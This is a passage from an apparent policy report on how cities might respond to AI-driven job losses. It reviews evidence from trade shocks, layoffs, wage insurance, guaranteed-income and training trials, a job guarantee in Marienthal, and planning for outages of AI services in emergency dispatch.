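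These figures compare more exposed places with less exposed ones, so they leave out anything that affected the whole country, such as cheaper goods. The 2021 paper tried to account for this and found that average real incomes fell in 82 zones, home to 6.3% of Americans, even with a generous estimate of what consumers saved.

### Recovery of places and people

China's export surge levelled off around 2010, so the same economists could test whether the damage faded afterwards. It had not by 2019. Over the two decades, income per person grew 1.76 percentage points less in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The fall in the share of adults with any job was about 86% as large as the fall in the share working in manufacturing, so new work had made up for little of the loss.

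*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) then used payroll and census records to follow individual workers. It found that the number of jobs had recovered but the original workers had not. For each standard deviation of exposure, a zone had lost factory jobs equal to 1.4% of its original working-age population by 2019, or about one manufacturing job in seven. It had gained jobs in other industries equal to 3.5% of that population, so it had more jobs overall than a less exposed zone. All of that net gain came after 2010. The share of adults in work was still about one percentage point lower because the population had also grown.

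Most of the new jobs went to new workers, including many who had been too young to work in 2000 and immigrants taking their first American job. More than half of the gains were in health and education, and much of the rest was in shops and restaurants. These industries generally paid less than the factories had. Former factory workers became less likely to take a job in another area. Those who had started in the lowest-paid third had lasting employment losses, while those in the best-paid third had almost caught up by 2019.

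The researchers suggest that pensions and public health insurance for ageing factory workers paid for much of the new work in hospitals and clinics, though they did not test this. Their results matter for London's planned jobs dashboard because a count of jobs alone would have shown these American towns recovering. To learn how displaced residents are doing, a city has to track those residents over time.

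The two papers, which used different data and controls, reached different results on population. The 2021 paper found small net departures, all among immigrants and people aged 25 to 39, while the 2025 paper found that the population of exposed zones grew. Both found the same lasting fall in the employment rate, so that result is safer to rely on.

Manufacturing regions in Norway, Spain, France, Italy, Britain and Australia also lost jobs to Chinese competition. Losses were smaller in Germany and Switzerland, which sold much more to China as it grew. Some Japanese regions gained jobs, partly because their factories could buy cheaper Chinese parts.

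### Mass layoffs, coal and military bases

Studies of mass layoffs follow workers whose employer suddenly cut a large part of its staff, because these workers are less likely to have lost their jobs through poor performance. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used Pennsylvania records to compare long-serving workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar workers who kept theirs. Five to six years later, the displaced workers were still earning about 25% less than they would have had they kept their jobs.

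Laid-off workers lose more earnings when unemployment is high. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, estimated that American men with at least three years in a job lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over the following two decades if they were laid off when national unemployment was below 6%. When unemployment was above 8%, they lost 2.8 years. A city therefore faces a greater threat from 10,000 layoffs in one bad year than from the same number spread over a decade of growth.

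National institutions probably matter too. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau et al., 2023) found that displaced workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much of their earnings as those in Denmark and Sweden. Much of the gap arose because workers in southern Europe were less likely to find another job.

American coal mining shrank from 263,600 workers in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000. In their 2021 paper, Autor, Dorn and Hanson applied their method to the coalfields and found the same pattern as in the factory towns. Employment rates in the most affected zones were still lower in 2006, and pay per worker was lower even in 2019. Population did not fall noticeably until about 25 years after the decline began. The average effect across the country was much smaller than that of Chinese imports because only about a third of zones had any coal jobs.

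British coalfields also took decades to replace their jobs. *Twenty Years On* (Beatty, Fothergill and Powell, 2007) estimated that new jobs in other industries had replaced only about 60% of the men's jobs lost from coal in England and Wales since 1981. Many former miners had moved onto incapacity benefits, so they did not count as unemployed. The study compared conditions over time and was not a full natural experiment, but its results match the American finding that people leave the labour force more readily than they leave the area.

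Military base closures are the most encouraging case. Hooker and Knetter's *Measuring the Economic Effects of Military Base Closures* (2001) found that American counties mostly lost only the jobs on the base, and that income per person barely changed. One likely reason is that soldiers and their families move away when a base closes, so fewer unemployed people remain. The county also knows the closing date in advance and can reuse the land, the buildings and sometimes a runway. An office district that lost its tenants would also have buildings to reuse, but it wouldn't get the same notice, and its former workers would still live nearby.

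### Which places recovered

Hickory and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, were among the 5% of zones most exposed to Chinese imports after 2000. In Hickory, 43% of working-age adults worked in manufacturing and 16% had a degree, compared with 17% and 34% in Raleigh. Autor and colleagues used the pair to introduce a comparison of all zones, grouped by their share of graduates.

In the less educated half, each extra percentage point of import competition lowered the overall employment rate by 2.5 percentage points by 2019. The drop was larger than the loss of factory jobs, so other local employers must have cut jobs too. In the more educated half, the overall employment rate eventually rose, and the effect on income per person had almost disappeared by 2016.

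The second result is worse for city budgets than it looks. The working-age population of the more educated zones fell by about 9% for each point of import competition, relative to less exposed zones. This decline contributed more to the recovery in the employment rate than new jobs did. The residents who remained were doing well, but there were fewer of them to pay for the same roads and pipes.

Industrial variety also seemed to help, because the losses were concentrated in zones that depended on a few industries. The researchers call this finding tentative, since most of the differences between specialised and varied zones could have been due to chance. Some older cities found new specialities. Boston, for example, moved into biomedical research, and Pittsburgh into health care, robotics and software. Both had major universities, and the 2025 paper treats them as exceptions.

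Recovery also depended on the type of shock. Zones that the 2008 financial crisis hit hardest had regained more than two-thirds of the drop in their employment rate by 2016, although progress then stalled. In a recession, many employers cut jobs that they need to fill again when customers return. Companies that closed furniture factories because of Chinese competition had no such reason to reopen them.

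### Trade Adjustment Assistance and wage insurance

Trade Adjustment Assistance was the main American programme for workers who lost jobs to imports. It paid for retraining and extended income support, but only after federal officials agreed that trade had caused the layoff. It reached few of the people who needed it. Autor and colleagues estimated in 2013 that for every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, spending on the programme rose by 23 cents per resident, while disability insurance payments rose by $8.40.

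Evaluations of the programme disagree. In an official evaluation, D'Amico and Schochet (2012) matched participants with similar people claiming unemployment benefits and found that participants still earned less four years later. But people who enter a long training programme may have worse prospects in ways that matching does not capture.

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) avoids this problem by using the fact that groups of workers were assigned almost at random to the officials who judged their applications, some of whom were more lenient than others. Workers who received help because of a lenient official earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, even though they gave up income while training. Their yearly advantage had faded by the end of that period. This is stronger evidence than the matched comparison, but it covers workers whose applications could have gone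 either way, and the result might differ for clear-cut cases.

The programme also offered wage insurance, a payment covering part of the pay cut in a new job. Under the rules for most of the 2010s, workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for two years, up to $10,000 in total, if the new job paid no more than $50,000. Someone who went from $45,000 to $35,000 would get $5,000 a year. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. The researchers estimated that extra tax revenue and savings on unemployment payments covered the cost of the wage insurance.

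Wage insurance pays people only if they take a job, whereas disability and retirement benefits mostly require them to stop working. That makes it a promising model for mid-career office staff. But the evidence comes from a small scheme for older workers, and wage insurance doesn't help people who can't find a job.

The programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022. A version for AI would have even more trouble establishing why people lost their jobs. Officials could check import figures for a shoe factory, but they would struggle to prove that software had replaced an insurance clerk, and employers rarely give that reason on New York's layoff form. Autor and colleagues argued in 2021 that losing a job is presumably just as harmful whatever the cause. A city could avoid having to prove the cause by supporting anyone who has lost a long-held job.

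### Investment in struggling places

Governments can also invest in creating jobs near people who have lost theirs. Autor and colleagues noted in 2025 that little research had tested whether such investment reduces the harm from a trade shock. The better evidence comes from programmes that began for other reasons.

In 1933 the American government created the Tennessee Valley Authority to build dams, power stations and roads in a poor rural region. *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2014) compares the region with others where Congress considered similar authorities but never created them. Farm employment grew while the subsidies lasted and then fell back, but manufacturing, which paid better, kept growing long after they ended. The gains from factories clustering in the valley were offset by losses in other regions, so the country as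 a whole benefited much less than the valley did.

British governments have offered firms grants to invest in areas with high unemployment. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) used changes in European rules, which made some areas eligible for larger grants and others for smaller ones, to measure the effect of these grants. Raising the maximum grant by ten percentage points of a project's cost increased manufacturing employment by about 10%. The whole increase came from small firms, while large ones took the money without expanding. A council with a limited budget therefore has good reason to limit its grants to small firms.

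Location matters as well as firm size. Austin, Glaeser and Summers, cited in the 2021 paper, found that extra demand for workers raises employment more where many people are already out of work. But newcomers took most of the jobs that appeared in trade-hit towns after 2010, and jobs created by a local subsidy could easily go to newcomers too. Requiring firms to recruit some staff through the local job centre might direct more of the benefit to displaced residents, though none of these studies tested such a requirement.

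### How far the comparison with AI holds

There is some early evidence that AI has similar local effects. *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) found that employment and wages fell more in American commuting zones where more firms had adopted AI. Like the import studies, it compares places with one another. In its model of the whole economy, national employment can rise or fall, depending on how much money AI saves the firms that use it.

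*AI versus the China Shock*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, presents the optimistic case. Most of the 5% of workers with the highest exposure to Chinese imports had no education beyond high school, whereas most workers who could have at least half their tasks done by AI have a degree. Education and pay protected people during the China shock. Low-paid workers in the exposed industries lost the equivalent of 1.2 years' earnings over 16 years, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing.

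This argument depends on why those better-paid workers did well. An engineer at a failing furniture company could move to one of the many employers hiring graduates, and the same demand for graduates helped Raleigh recover. If AI reduces that demand in general, a degree would offer less protection. The averages also hide the clerical workers with few savings or alternatives, who resemble the people the China shock hurt most.

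EIG's other main argument is that exposure to AI is spread more evenly across places than exposure to Chinese imports was. The ten zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, compared with 1.2 times for the ten most exposed to AI. David Autor, one of the economists behind the import studies, makes a similar point in Gardels, *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*. He says America has already lost millions of clerical jobs, but "there is no clerical capital of America" where everyone could see them disappear. When losses are thinly spread, each local economy has a better chance of absorbing them.

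But those ratios measure only how unevenly exposure is spread, and an evenly spread shock can still be large. On EIG's broadest definition, 27% of workers are highly exposed to AI, compared with 5% for Chinese imports. If the same ratios applied to these shares, about 29% of workers in the ten worst-hit zones would have been highly exposed to imports and about 32% to AI. This is only an illustration, because far fewer people lose their jobs than are exposed, but it suggests that a typical city could face a shock as large as the one that only the hardest-hit towns faced before.

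If many cities lost jobs at once, displaced workers would have fewer places to go, and neighbouring governments would also be asking for help. EIG replies that a national slump would be easier to treat than a local one, because a central bank can cut interest rates for the whole country. Lower rates would support spending and construction, but they would do less for an accountant whose work a program can do for a fraction of the salary.

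Autor also expects AI to affect employers differently from Chinese competition, which wiped out whole industries. AI should let many firms produce more with fewer inputs, which is good for business but not necessarily for staff. A city might then keep its companies and their taxes while losing wages and commuters, much as in New York's Job Replacement scenario. That would hurt the city's budget less than factory closures would, but it would be no easier on the people who lose work.

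The loss of entry-level jobs was a large part of the China shock. Autor and colleagues found in 2025 that manufacturing employment fell in areas exposed to Chinese imports mainly because fewer young men started factory work, and only partly because existing workers left.

Evidence on young people who start work during a recession is mildly reassuring. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that a typical recession cut Canadian graduates' initial earnings by about 9%. The gap halved within five years and closed within ten, partly because they moved to better employers as hiring recovered. Graduates could not catch up this way if junior jobs never returned.

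Pace is the hardest difference to judge. Fortune (2026) points out that Detroit declined over decades, while Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expects half of entry-level office jobs to go within a year and a half. A displaced clerk would need longer than that to finish a two-year college course. EIG thinks a shock that fast is unlikely, because companies would first need far more data centres and computing equipment than they have. It also concedes that sudden losses on that scale would have no precedent, which would make the China shock a poor guide. That shock built up over nearly two decades, and exposed American towns needed more than ten years to replace the jobs they lost.

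## Trials of cash payments, retraining and guaranteed jobs

Researchers have run trials of other help besides wage insurance, including monthly cash, training for a particular industry and a guaranteed job. Few of the participants had lost a job to AI, and many had not lost a job, so a city has to judge how closely those participants resemble the office staff it expects to help.

### Stockton's $500 a month

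Stockton, a California city of about 320,000 people, ran the trial that made guaranteed income popular with American mayors. From early 2019, the Stockton Economic Empowerment Demonstration (SEED) used donated money to pay 131 residents $500 a month for two years. They could spend it on anything and kept it whether or not they worked. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (West and Castro, 2023) reports that the researchers invited 4,200 households in the city's poorer neighbourhoods to apply, then randomly assigned applicants to the payments or to a control group of 200.

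In the first year, recipients' incomes typically varied by 19% from month to month, compared with 26% in the control group. For someone living on $2,000 a month, that is a swing of $380 instead of $520. Recipients' average score on a psychological distress questionnaire fell from 21.3 to 18.4, while the control group's stayed at about 21. A score below 20 suggests that a person is well. About half of recipients could cover a $400 emergency, compared with about 30% of the control group.

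Most of these gains disappeared once the pandemic began, and West and Castro found no lasting effect six months after the payments stopped. Even the first-year results are uncertain, because the difference in income swings passed a one-sided statistical test but would have narrowly failed the more common two-sided one. By the last survey, only about 55% of recipients and 35% of the control group were still taking part.

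The payments had no statistically significant effect on work in the final analysis, although early reports of a jump in employment among recipients had attracted much of the attention. The measure of employment counted stay-at-home parents and carers as employed, and the comparison after one year covered only 111 people, too few to detect anything but a large change. In interviews, some recipients said they used the money to take risks. One left a job for an internship because he knew he could pay his bills in the meantime.

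### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

OpenResearch, a non-profit backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, ran a much larger trial that shows the effect on work more clearly. It studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low household incomes. A random 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payments were worth about 40% of participants' average household income. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, checked survey answers against employers' reports to the state, and 96% of participants answered the final survey.

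Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than the control group, and they worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, but their households' other income fell by about $3,200, or 28 cents for each extra dollar, which left the average household about $8,200 better off.

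Spells without work lengthened from an average of 7.8 months to 8.6, but the extra time did not lead to better jobs, and the researchers could rule out a wage gain of more than 58 cents. Recipients used most of their freed time for leisure. They were more interested in starting a business but no more likely to have done so, and they did not earn significantly more degrees. They spent most of the money as it arrived, mainly on everyday goods and services, and saved little.

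The effects on health were brief, as in Stockton. Recipients had less stress, mental distress and hunger in the first year but not in the second or third, according to OpenResearch's report, as quoted by Futurism. *Does Income Affect Health?*, a companion paper by Miller and colleagues, used surveys and blood tests and found no improvement in physical health, although recipients used more medical care.

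OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million that the trial paid out, according to the University of Toronto. The findings disappointed many supporters of basic income, even though readers might suspect a trial funded largely by OpenAI of favouring it. Smaller American trials had broadly consistent results. Vivalt and colleagues report that payments of $400 a month in Chelsea, Massachusetts, and $333 a month to new mothers in four cities had no detectable effect on employment, while about $450 a month in Compton, California, moderately reduced recipients' other income.

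At the start of the OpenResearch trial, 58% of participants had a job, according to Pathways to Work, a US government database of employment research. A Finnish trial is closer to the case of a displaced worker because all its participants were unemployed. In 2017 and 2018 Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept if they found a job. The trial's final evaluation found that they worked about six days more over a year than the control group and felt more secure. The payment mostly replaced a benefit that people would have lost by working, which may be why employment rose slightly among participants in Finland but fell among those in Texas and Illinois.

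### Payments for people who lose work to AI

The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 guaranteed-income pilots in the United States over the past decade. The first pilot for people who had lost work to AI, the AI Dividend, began in March 2026. Two non-profit organisations, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, run it and pay 25 to 50 workers $1,000 a month for a year. According to a report reposted by BIEN (2026), an international basic-income network, the pilot started with $300,000, which is enough for 25 people. The organisers want to distribute $3 million in 2026, enough for 250 people, by pressing AI companies to contribute.

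A group of 25 to 50 people is too small to measure an effect on employment, even with a control group. The pilot could still show how to verify that someone lost work to AI. The American programme for workers displaced by trade had difficulty verifying that trade was the cause. The pilot accepts people who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities, so freelance designers who have lost commissions could qualify.

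Ann Arbor, Michigan, has tried something similar for self-employed people with low incomes, without asking why their income was low. Shaw reports in *What a guaranteed income pilot reveals about gig workers in Ann Arbor* that the city's pilot paid 100 gig workers and small entrepreneurs $528 a month for two years, at a total cost of $1.6 million. The payments add up to about $1.27 million, so roughly a fifth of the budget must have gone on running and studying the scheme.

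### Training for a local industry

Sectoral programmes train people for jobs in one industry, and local employers help decide what they teach. Project QUEST in San Antonio, Texas, began in the early 1990s after Levi Strauss closed a clothing factory there and laid off about 1,000 people. It pays for college courses, mostly in health care, provides regular counselling, and helps students with childcare, transport and basic maths. Roder and Elliott's *Nine Year Gains* (2019) followed 410 applicants who were randomly assigned to the programme or a control group. Those in the programme earned less at first because they were studying. By the ninth year, they earned about $5,000 a year more than the control group.

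WorkAdvance tested shorter courses on 2,564 low-paid or unemployed adults in New York, Oklahoma and Ohio, starting in 2011. *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy* (Hendra et al., 2016) found that participants earned 14% more than the control group in the second year. Those at Per Scholas, which trained computer-support technicians in the Bronx, earned about a quarter more, but a Brooklyn organisation that trained people for environmental clean-up work produced no clear gain. Cities therefore can't assume that a programme will succeed just because it has links with employers.

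General training has a weaker record. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson and colleagues, 2017) reports on a trial in 28 American areas whose participants included many laid-off workers. Some could get public money for a course of their choice, while others could get only help from job-centre staff. After 30 months, access to training money had raised earnings little or not at all. That may be too early to judge longer courses, since Project QUEST's benefits also took years to appear.

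*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz et al., 2022) found that WorkAdvance raised earnings mainly by moving people into better-paid occupations and less by getting more of them into work. Participants left with certificates that many employers recognised, and staff could recommend them to firms that would normally have overlooked them. The programmes also chose their students carefully. WorkAdvance accepted only about one applicant in five, so a city that opened the same course to every displaced resident should expect smaller average gains.

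These trials all enrolled people before chatbots became common, and AI has since changed the prospects for some of the jobs. Per Scholas had the best results in WorkAdvance, but it trained people for computer support. Much of that work is answering routine questions and diagnosing faults, and current AI can do a good deal of it. Nursing, Project QUEST's main field, is less exposed because it involves more physical care, though the programme also trained medical coders, who turn patients' records into billing codes. Truck driving and machine maintenance, which WorkAdvance taught in Tulsa, are safer from language models than office work. No trial has shown whether laid-off office workers in their fifties would take such jobs or keep them.

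A city can copy the method but choose its own occupations. It could ask employers for firm hiring plans before each course, check how many of the job's tasks AI already does, and end a course when its graduates no longer find work in that field.

### Stockton's AI strategy

While Stockton was preparing its cash trial, Mayor Michael Tubbs's office also asked the consultancy Oxford Insights to plan for automation. Tubbs expected residents who lost their jobs to turn to city hall. The resulting report, *AI and the Future of Work in Stockton* (Martinho-Truswell, Asare et al., 2019), described itself as the first city-level strategy of its kind in the world.

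A strategy for Stockton estimated that automation could affect 13% of the city's 130,673 jobs within five years, 54% within 15 years and 62% in the longer term. Most of the affected jobs were expected to be in construction, transport and manufacturing, but exposure maps from the 2020s show the reverse. The strategy also suggested partnerships with coding schools, although computing later became one of the first fields in which people used AI heavily. These changes are a good reason to revise a training plan every year.

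Other recommendations have held up better. Martinho-Truswell and colleagues proposed an AI Council of up to 15 people from local government, colleges and business, and a permanent city hall post focused on the future of work. They also suggested using existing data to find residents whose jobs were most at risk, and paying for childcare and transport so that people could finish their training.

There is no clear public sign that Stockton adopted the strategy or set up the council. Tubbs lost re-election in 2020. The city has since used AI in its own services, spending nearly $240,000 a year on a system to spot graffiti and other code violations while seven code enforcement jobs were vacant, according to CBS News' *Stockton is first California city to use AI to bolster code enforcement*. The 2019 strategy had set out to answer how AI could affect local jobs. In April 2026 the regional council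 of governments invited residents to a talk in Stockton on the same question, according to the Escalon Times' *Council of Governments schedules AI webinar*.

### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and other social scientists studied Marienthal, an Austrian settlement where most residents lost their jobs when its only factory closed. They found that unemployment took away people's daily routine and sense of purpose as well as their pay. Ninety years later the regional employment service tested a job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. From October 2020 to March 2024 it offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months.

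Participants first had about eight weeks of training and counselling. If a private employer then hired them, the employment service paid the full cost of employing them for the first three months and two-thirds of it for the next nine. Anyone who didn't find such a job could work for a new social enterprise, which did carpentry, gardening and childcare, built a bike trail and refurbished the local museum. The jobs paid at least the union-negotiated minimum, around €1,500 a month, and nobody lost benefits for refusing one. Of 112 people who became eligible, 80 found work, including 45 at the social enterprise and 13 in unsubsidised jobs.

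In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. By February 2021, the early starters had been employed for 53% of the days since the programme began, compared with 6% for the later starters. Their average monthly income was €1,280, compared with €888 for the later starters. They also felt more financially secure and more active, and scored higher on recognition from other people. The two groups did not clearly differ in physical health, anxiety or depression.

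The second group soon started work too, so Kasy and Lehner estimated the longer-term effects by comparing participants with similar unemployed people in nearby towns. Over three and a half years, participants worked for an average of 771 days, compared with 216 for the people in nearby towns. Subsidised jobs accounted for most of the difference, but participants also spent 29 more days in unsubsidised jobs. Participants had been unemployed for about four and a half of the previous ten years, so many had little chance of being hired otherwise.

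Kasy and Lehner checked whether the job guarantee harmed other workers by comparing Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average of similar towns whose past unemployment had followed the same path. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, more than in any of 25 comparison towns. Total unemployment fell by about one point, a change that could easily have arisen by chance. Short-term unemployment did not clearly rise. The method would probably have detected the effect if every guaranteed job had displaced an ordinary one, but it could have missed a smaller loss. People in their first months of unemployment also found jobs faster than in the comparison towns, so they do not seem to have waited for a guaranteed job.

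The table gives average monthly public spending per person over the whole programme.

| | Gramatneusiedl | Comparison towns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment programmes | €858 | €127 | +€731 |
| Social benefits | €234 | €723 | −€489 |
| **Total** | **€1,092** | **€850** | **+€242** |

Lower benefit payments covered two-thirds of the extra programme spending, and taxes and social insurance contributions recovered some of the rest. In Austria the employment service paid for the programme, while the social insurance system saved on benefits. A city that paid the full cost of such a scheme would receive little of the saving.

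For a displaced accountant or insurance clerk, the guaranteed job would usually mean a large pay cut, since the average wage in Gramatneusiedl was €3,308 a month. It would make more sense as a last resort than as the first offer after an office closes.

### The bill for 10,000 workers

Paying $1,000 a month to 10,000 displaced workers would cost a city $120 million a year, three times what the OpenResearch trial paid out over three years. That would be a fifth of the annual budget of a mid-sized city that spends, say, $600 million, most of it already committed to police, fire crews, roads and pensions. The payment would still replace only 27% of a $45,000 salary.

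New York City could pay 10,000 people with less than 0.1 per cent of its budget. But in its comptroller's AI Shockwave scenario, 259,000 jobs are missing at the low point. Paying $1,000 a month to that many people would cost $3.1 billion a year, more than the city's entire rainy-day fund.

Training costs about as much per person, but the cost does not recur every year. WorkAdvance cost between $5,200 and $6,700 per participant and Project QUEST about $10,500, in the prices of the time. At those rates, 10,000 places would cost roughly $50 million to $105 million, provided colleges had room and employers had vacancies. At the Marienthal programme's average cost, a job guarantee for 10,000 people would cost about €103 million a year, or €29 million after savings on benefits.

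### Effects on a whole labour market

If people who get help in a trial take jobs that the control group would have filled, the trial shows a gain even though total employment hasn't changed. Crépon and colleagues (2013) tested for this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* by varying the share of young French graduates who received intensive job counselling in each of 235 areas. Those who received it were more likely to have a stable job after eight months, partly at the expense of other jobseekers in the same area. The displacement was worst where jobs were scarce, and the overall benefit was very small.

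Sectoral training could have the same problem after a large shock, if a city trained more nurses than its hospitals needed. A guaranteed job avoids this because the programme creates the work, though the social enterprise in Gramatneusiedl had to find useful tasks for only 45 people.

Cash payments could help or harm people who don't receive them. Recipients spend the money locally, which supports other jobs, but a trial of 1,000 people spread across two states could not detect this effect. Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that total employment there did not fall, although part-time work increased. The extra spending may have created enough work to offset any decline in how much recipients chose to work. However, the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, and Alaska was not losing its main source of jobs.

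The OpenResearch trial also ran while wages for low-paid Americans were rising quickly. If jobs were scarce, a recipient who searched for longer might leave a vacancy for someone else, so the fall in employment could be smaller. Nobody has tested whether cash helps a middle-income household keep its home when neighbours are losing their jobs and house prices are falling.

### Who would pay

Outside funders covered the payments in Stockton and the OpenResearch trial, so neither had to raise local taxes. A full-scale program would need tax money, and a city in the middle of a shock would be collecting less of it. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that each dollar of net public cost gives recipients about a dollar of benefit. Cash is therefore a reasonable way to share money with people who need it, but a city shouldn't expect the payments to bring in enough new tax revenue to fund themselves.

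Philanthropy and AI companies have begun to offer money, mostly for research and pilots. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US, a non-profit led by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, has more than $500 million for education and training, starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. The same sum would pay 10,000 displaced workers in one city $1,000 a month for about four years. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying AI's economic effects, including trials of public policies (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, though cities generally have no power to do either.

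People can also lose state or federal benefits when a city's payments raise their income. Some people left the Stockton trial or never applied because of this risk. Illinois passed a law protecting food, childcare and cash assistance for people in the OpenResearch trial, while in Texas only public health insurance and help with energy bills were protected. A city planning regular payments would need such exemptions in place before the first payment.

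National governments and US states are better placed than cities to fund long-term cash support or wage insurance, because they collect more of the taxes on income and profits and save more when people leave benefits. A city can more realistically pay for a few hundred training places in occupations where local employers have agreed to hire, and for short-term grants that prevent evictions while people wait for other help.

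## What disaster planning and community ties have achieved

The cash, courses and jobs in these trials took weeks or months to arrange. Floods, power cuts and computer failures come with far less warning, so cities prepare for them. Research on that preparation applies more directly to a sudden AI outage than to a slow loss of jobs.

### How local governments write a hazard plan

American cities and counties need an approved hazard plan to apply for federal mitigation grants, which pay for lasting protection such as flood defences. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Local Mitigation Planning Handbook* (2025) explains how to write one. Planners first list the hazards that could affect the area, using the state's plan, local records and residents' memories. They describe where each could strike, how bad it could get and how likely it is. Then they identify the people, buildings and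 services at risk and estimate the damage. Finally, they choose protective measures, assign each to an agency with a timetable and possible funding, and ask the council to adopt the plan. The process takes at least 18 months, and approval lasts five years.

Planners can express likelihood as a number, such as a 1% chance of a given flood each year, or as a defined term. "Highly likely" might mean once every one to ten years, and "unlikely" less than once every 50 years. FEMA warns against estimating likelihood just by dividing the number of past events by the years of records, because conditions change. This is a particular problem for AI services, which have a short record.

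In England, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires local emergency services, councils and health bodies to assess risks together. Waltham Forest Borough Resilience Forum's *Waltham Forest Community Risk Register* (2026) shows how one London borough does it. The forum starts with the national and London registers and removes risks that don't apply, such as coastal flooding. It rates the rest from low to very high, then decides which need emergency plans, training or exercises. It reviews the most serious risks every year and the whole register every two years. Ministers have announced a consultation on giving regional mayors a broader formal role in this work, according to Defence Online (2026).

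A continuity plan sets out how an office will keep working if it loses its building, staff or computers. San Francisco requires every department to write, test and maintain one for its critical systems. Its *Citywide Technology Resilience Standard* calls for yearly tests of systems that must be running again within four hours, and tests every two years for those that must be running within a day. Smaller places can start from a template, such as the one the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) provides for emergency call centres.

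### Planning for an AI outage in emergency dispatch

Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. In New Orleans, AI screens some duplicate calls about car crashes when no call-taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that a regional centre in Massachusetts plans to use AI for non-emergency calls in several languages.

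Suppose a city uses an AI service to answer non-emergency calls and translate for callers who speak little English. In a busy hour, the AI handles 20 of the 60 calls, and five call-takers answer eight each. If the service fails, each call-taker has 12 calls, and some callers can't make themselves understood. The city could plan for both the extra calls and the loss of translation.

| Planning step | Entry for the AI call service |
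|---|---|
| List the hazard | The service stops, or keeps running but translates wrongly |
| Rate likelihood and harm | Check the supplier's outage record; estimate the harm from four hours and from two weeks without the service |
| Find critical services | Restore emergency calls first, then translation, then non-emergency lines |
| Assign duties | The shift supervisor can switch the service off; a named manager calls in three more call-takers and human interpreters |
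| Rehearse | Switch the service off during a quiet shift and practise with test calls in several languages |
| Revise | Update the plan after each test and whenever the supplier changes the model or contract |

The plan fails if the city has cut the jobs of the people it expects to call in. Sending calls to a neighbouring centre, as Oakland did when its dispatch system froze in October 2026, may also fail if both centres use the same AI supplier, so a city should find out what its backup centre relies on. Wrong translations are harder to notice than a dead phone line, so staff would also need to check a sample of calls every day.

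No published local hazard plan appears to list the loss of an AI service as a separate hazard. Waltham Forest's highest risks include cyberattacks and the loss of all phone networks, but not AI. Howard County's *Hazard Information* lists 25 hazards for its part of Maryland, including cyber incidents and utility disruption, but not AI. Digital Watch's *AI added to St Helens council strategic risk register* reports that St Helens Council in north-west England has added "AI and digital disruption" to its register. However, councils use strategic risk registers to manage threats to their own objectives, not to direct an emergency response.

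The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a new risk called "digital resilience failure", based partly on the global IT outage of July 2024. The register puts its likelihood at 5% to 25% within five years and its impact at the second-highest level. This category could cover the failure of an AI service. The government classes AI itself as a chronic risk, one that does gradual damage over many years, and assesses it separately from sudden emergencies.

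Federal funding rules help explain why American hazard mitigation plans concentrate on natural hazards. Planners may include cyberattacks and technical failures, but FEMA does not review those parts. All 59 local and tribal plans examined in *Local Hazard Mitigation Plan (LHMP) Energy Security Preliminary Assessment* (Sleiman and Johnston, 2026) linked natural hazards to energy failures, but far fewer considered other causes. Craftsbury, Vermont, explained in its plan that FEMA does not fund mitigation of man-made hazards. An American city that wants to prepare for AI outages may find it easier to start with its continuity plan, which it can change without waiting for the hazard mitigation plan's next five-year update.

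### The year-2000 computer bug

Cities have prepared for a large software failure before. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Local governments had to check their payroll, traffic signals, water plants and emergency lines. In July 1999, Congress's audit office reported that America's 21 largest cities had finished this work for an average of 45% of their key services, and that only seven had completed contingency plans.

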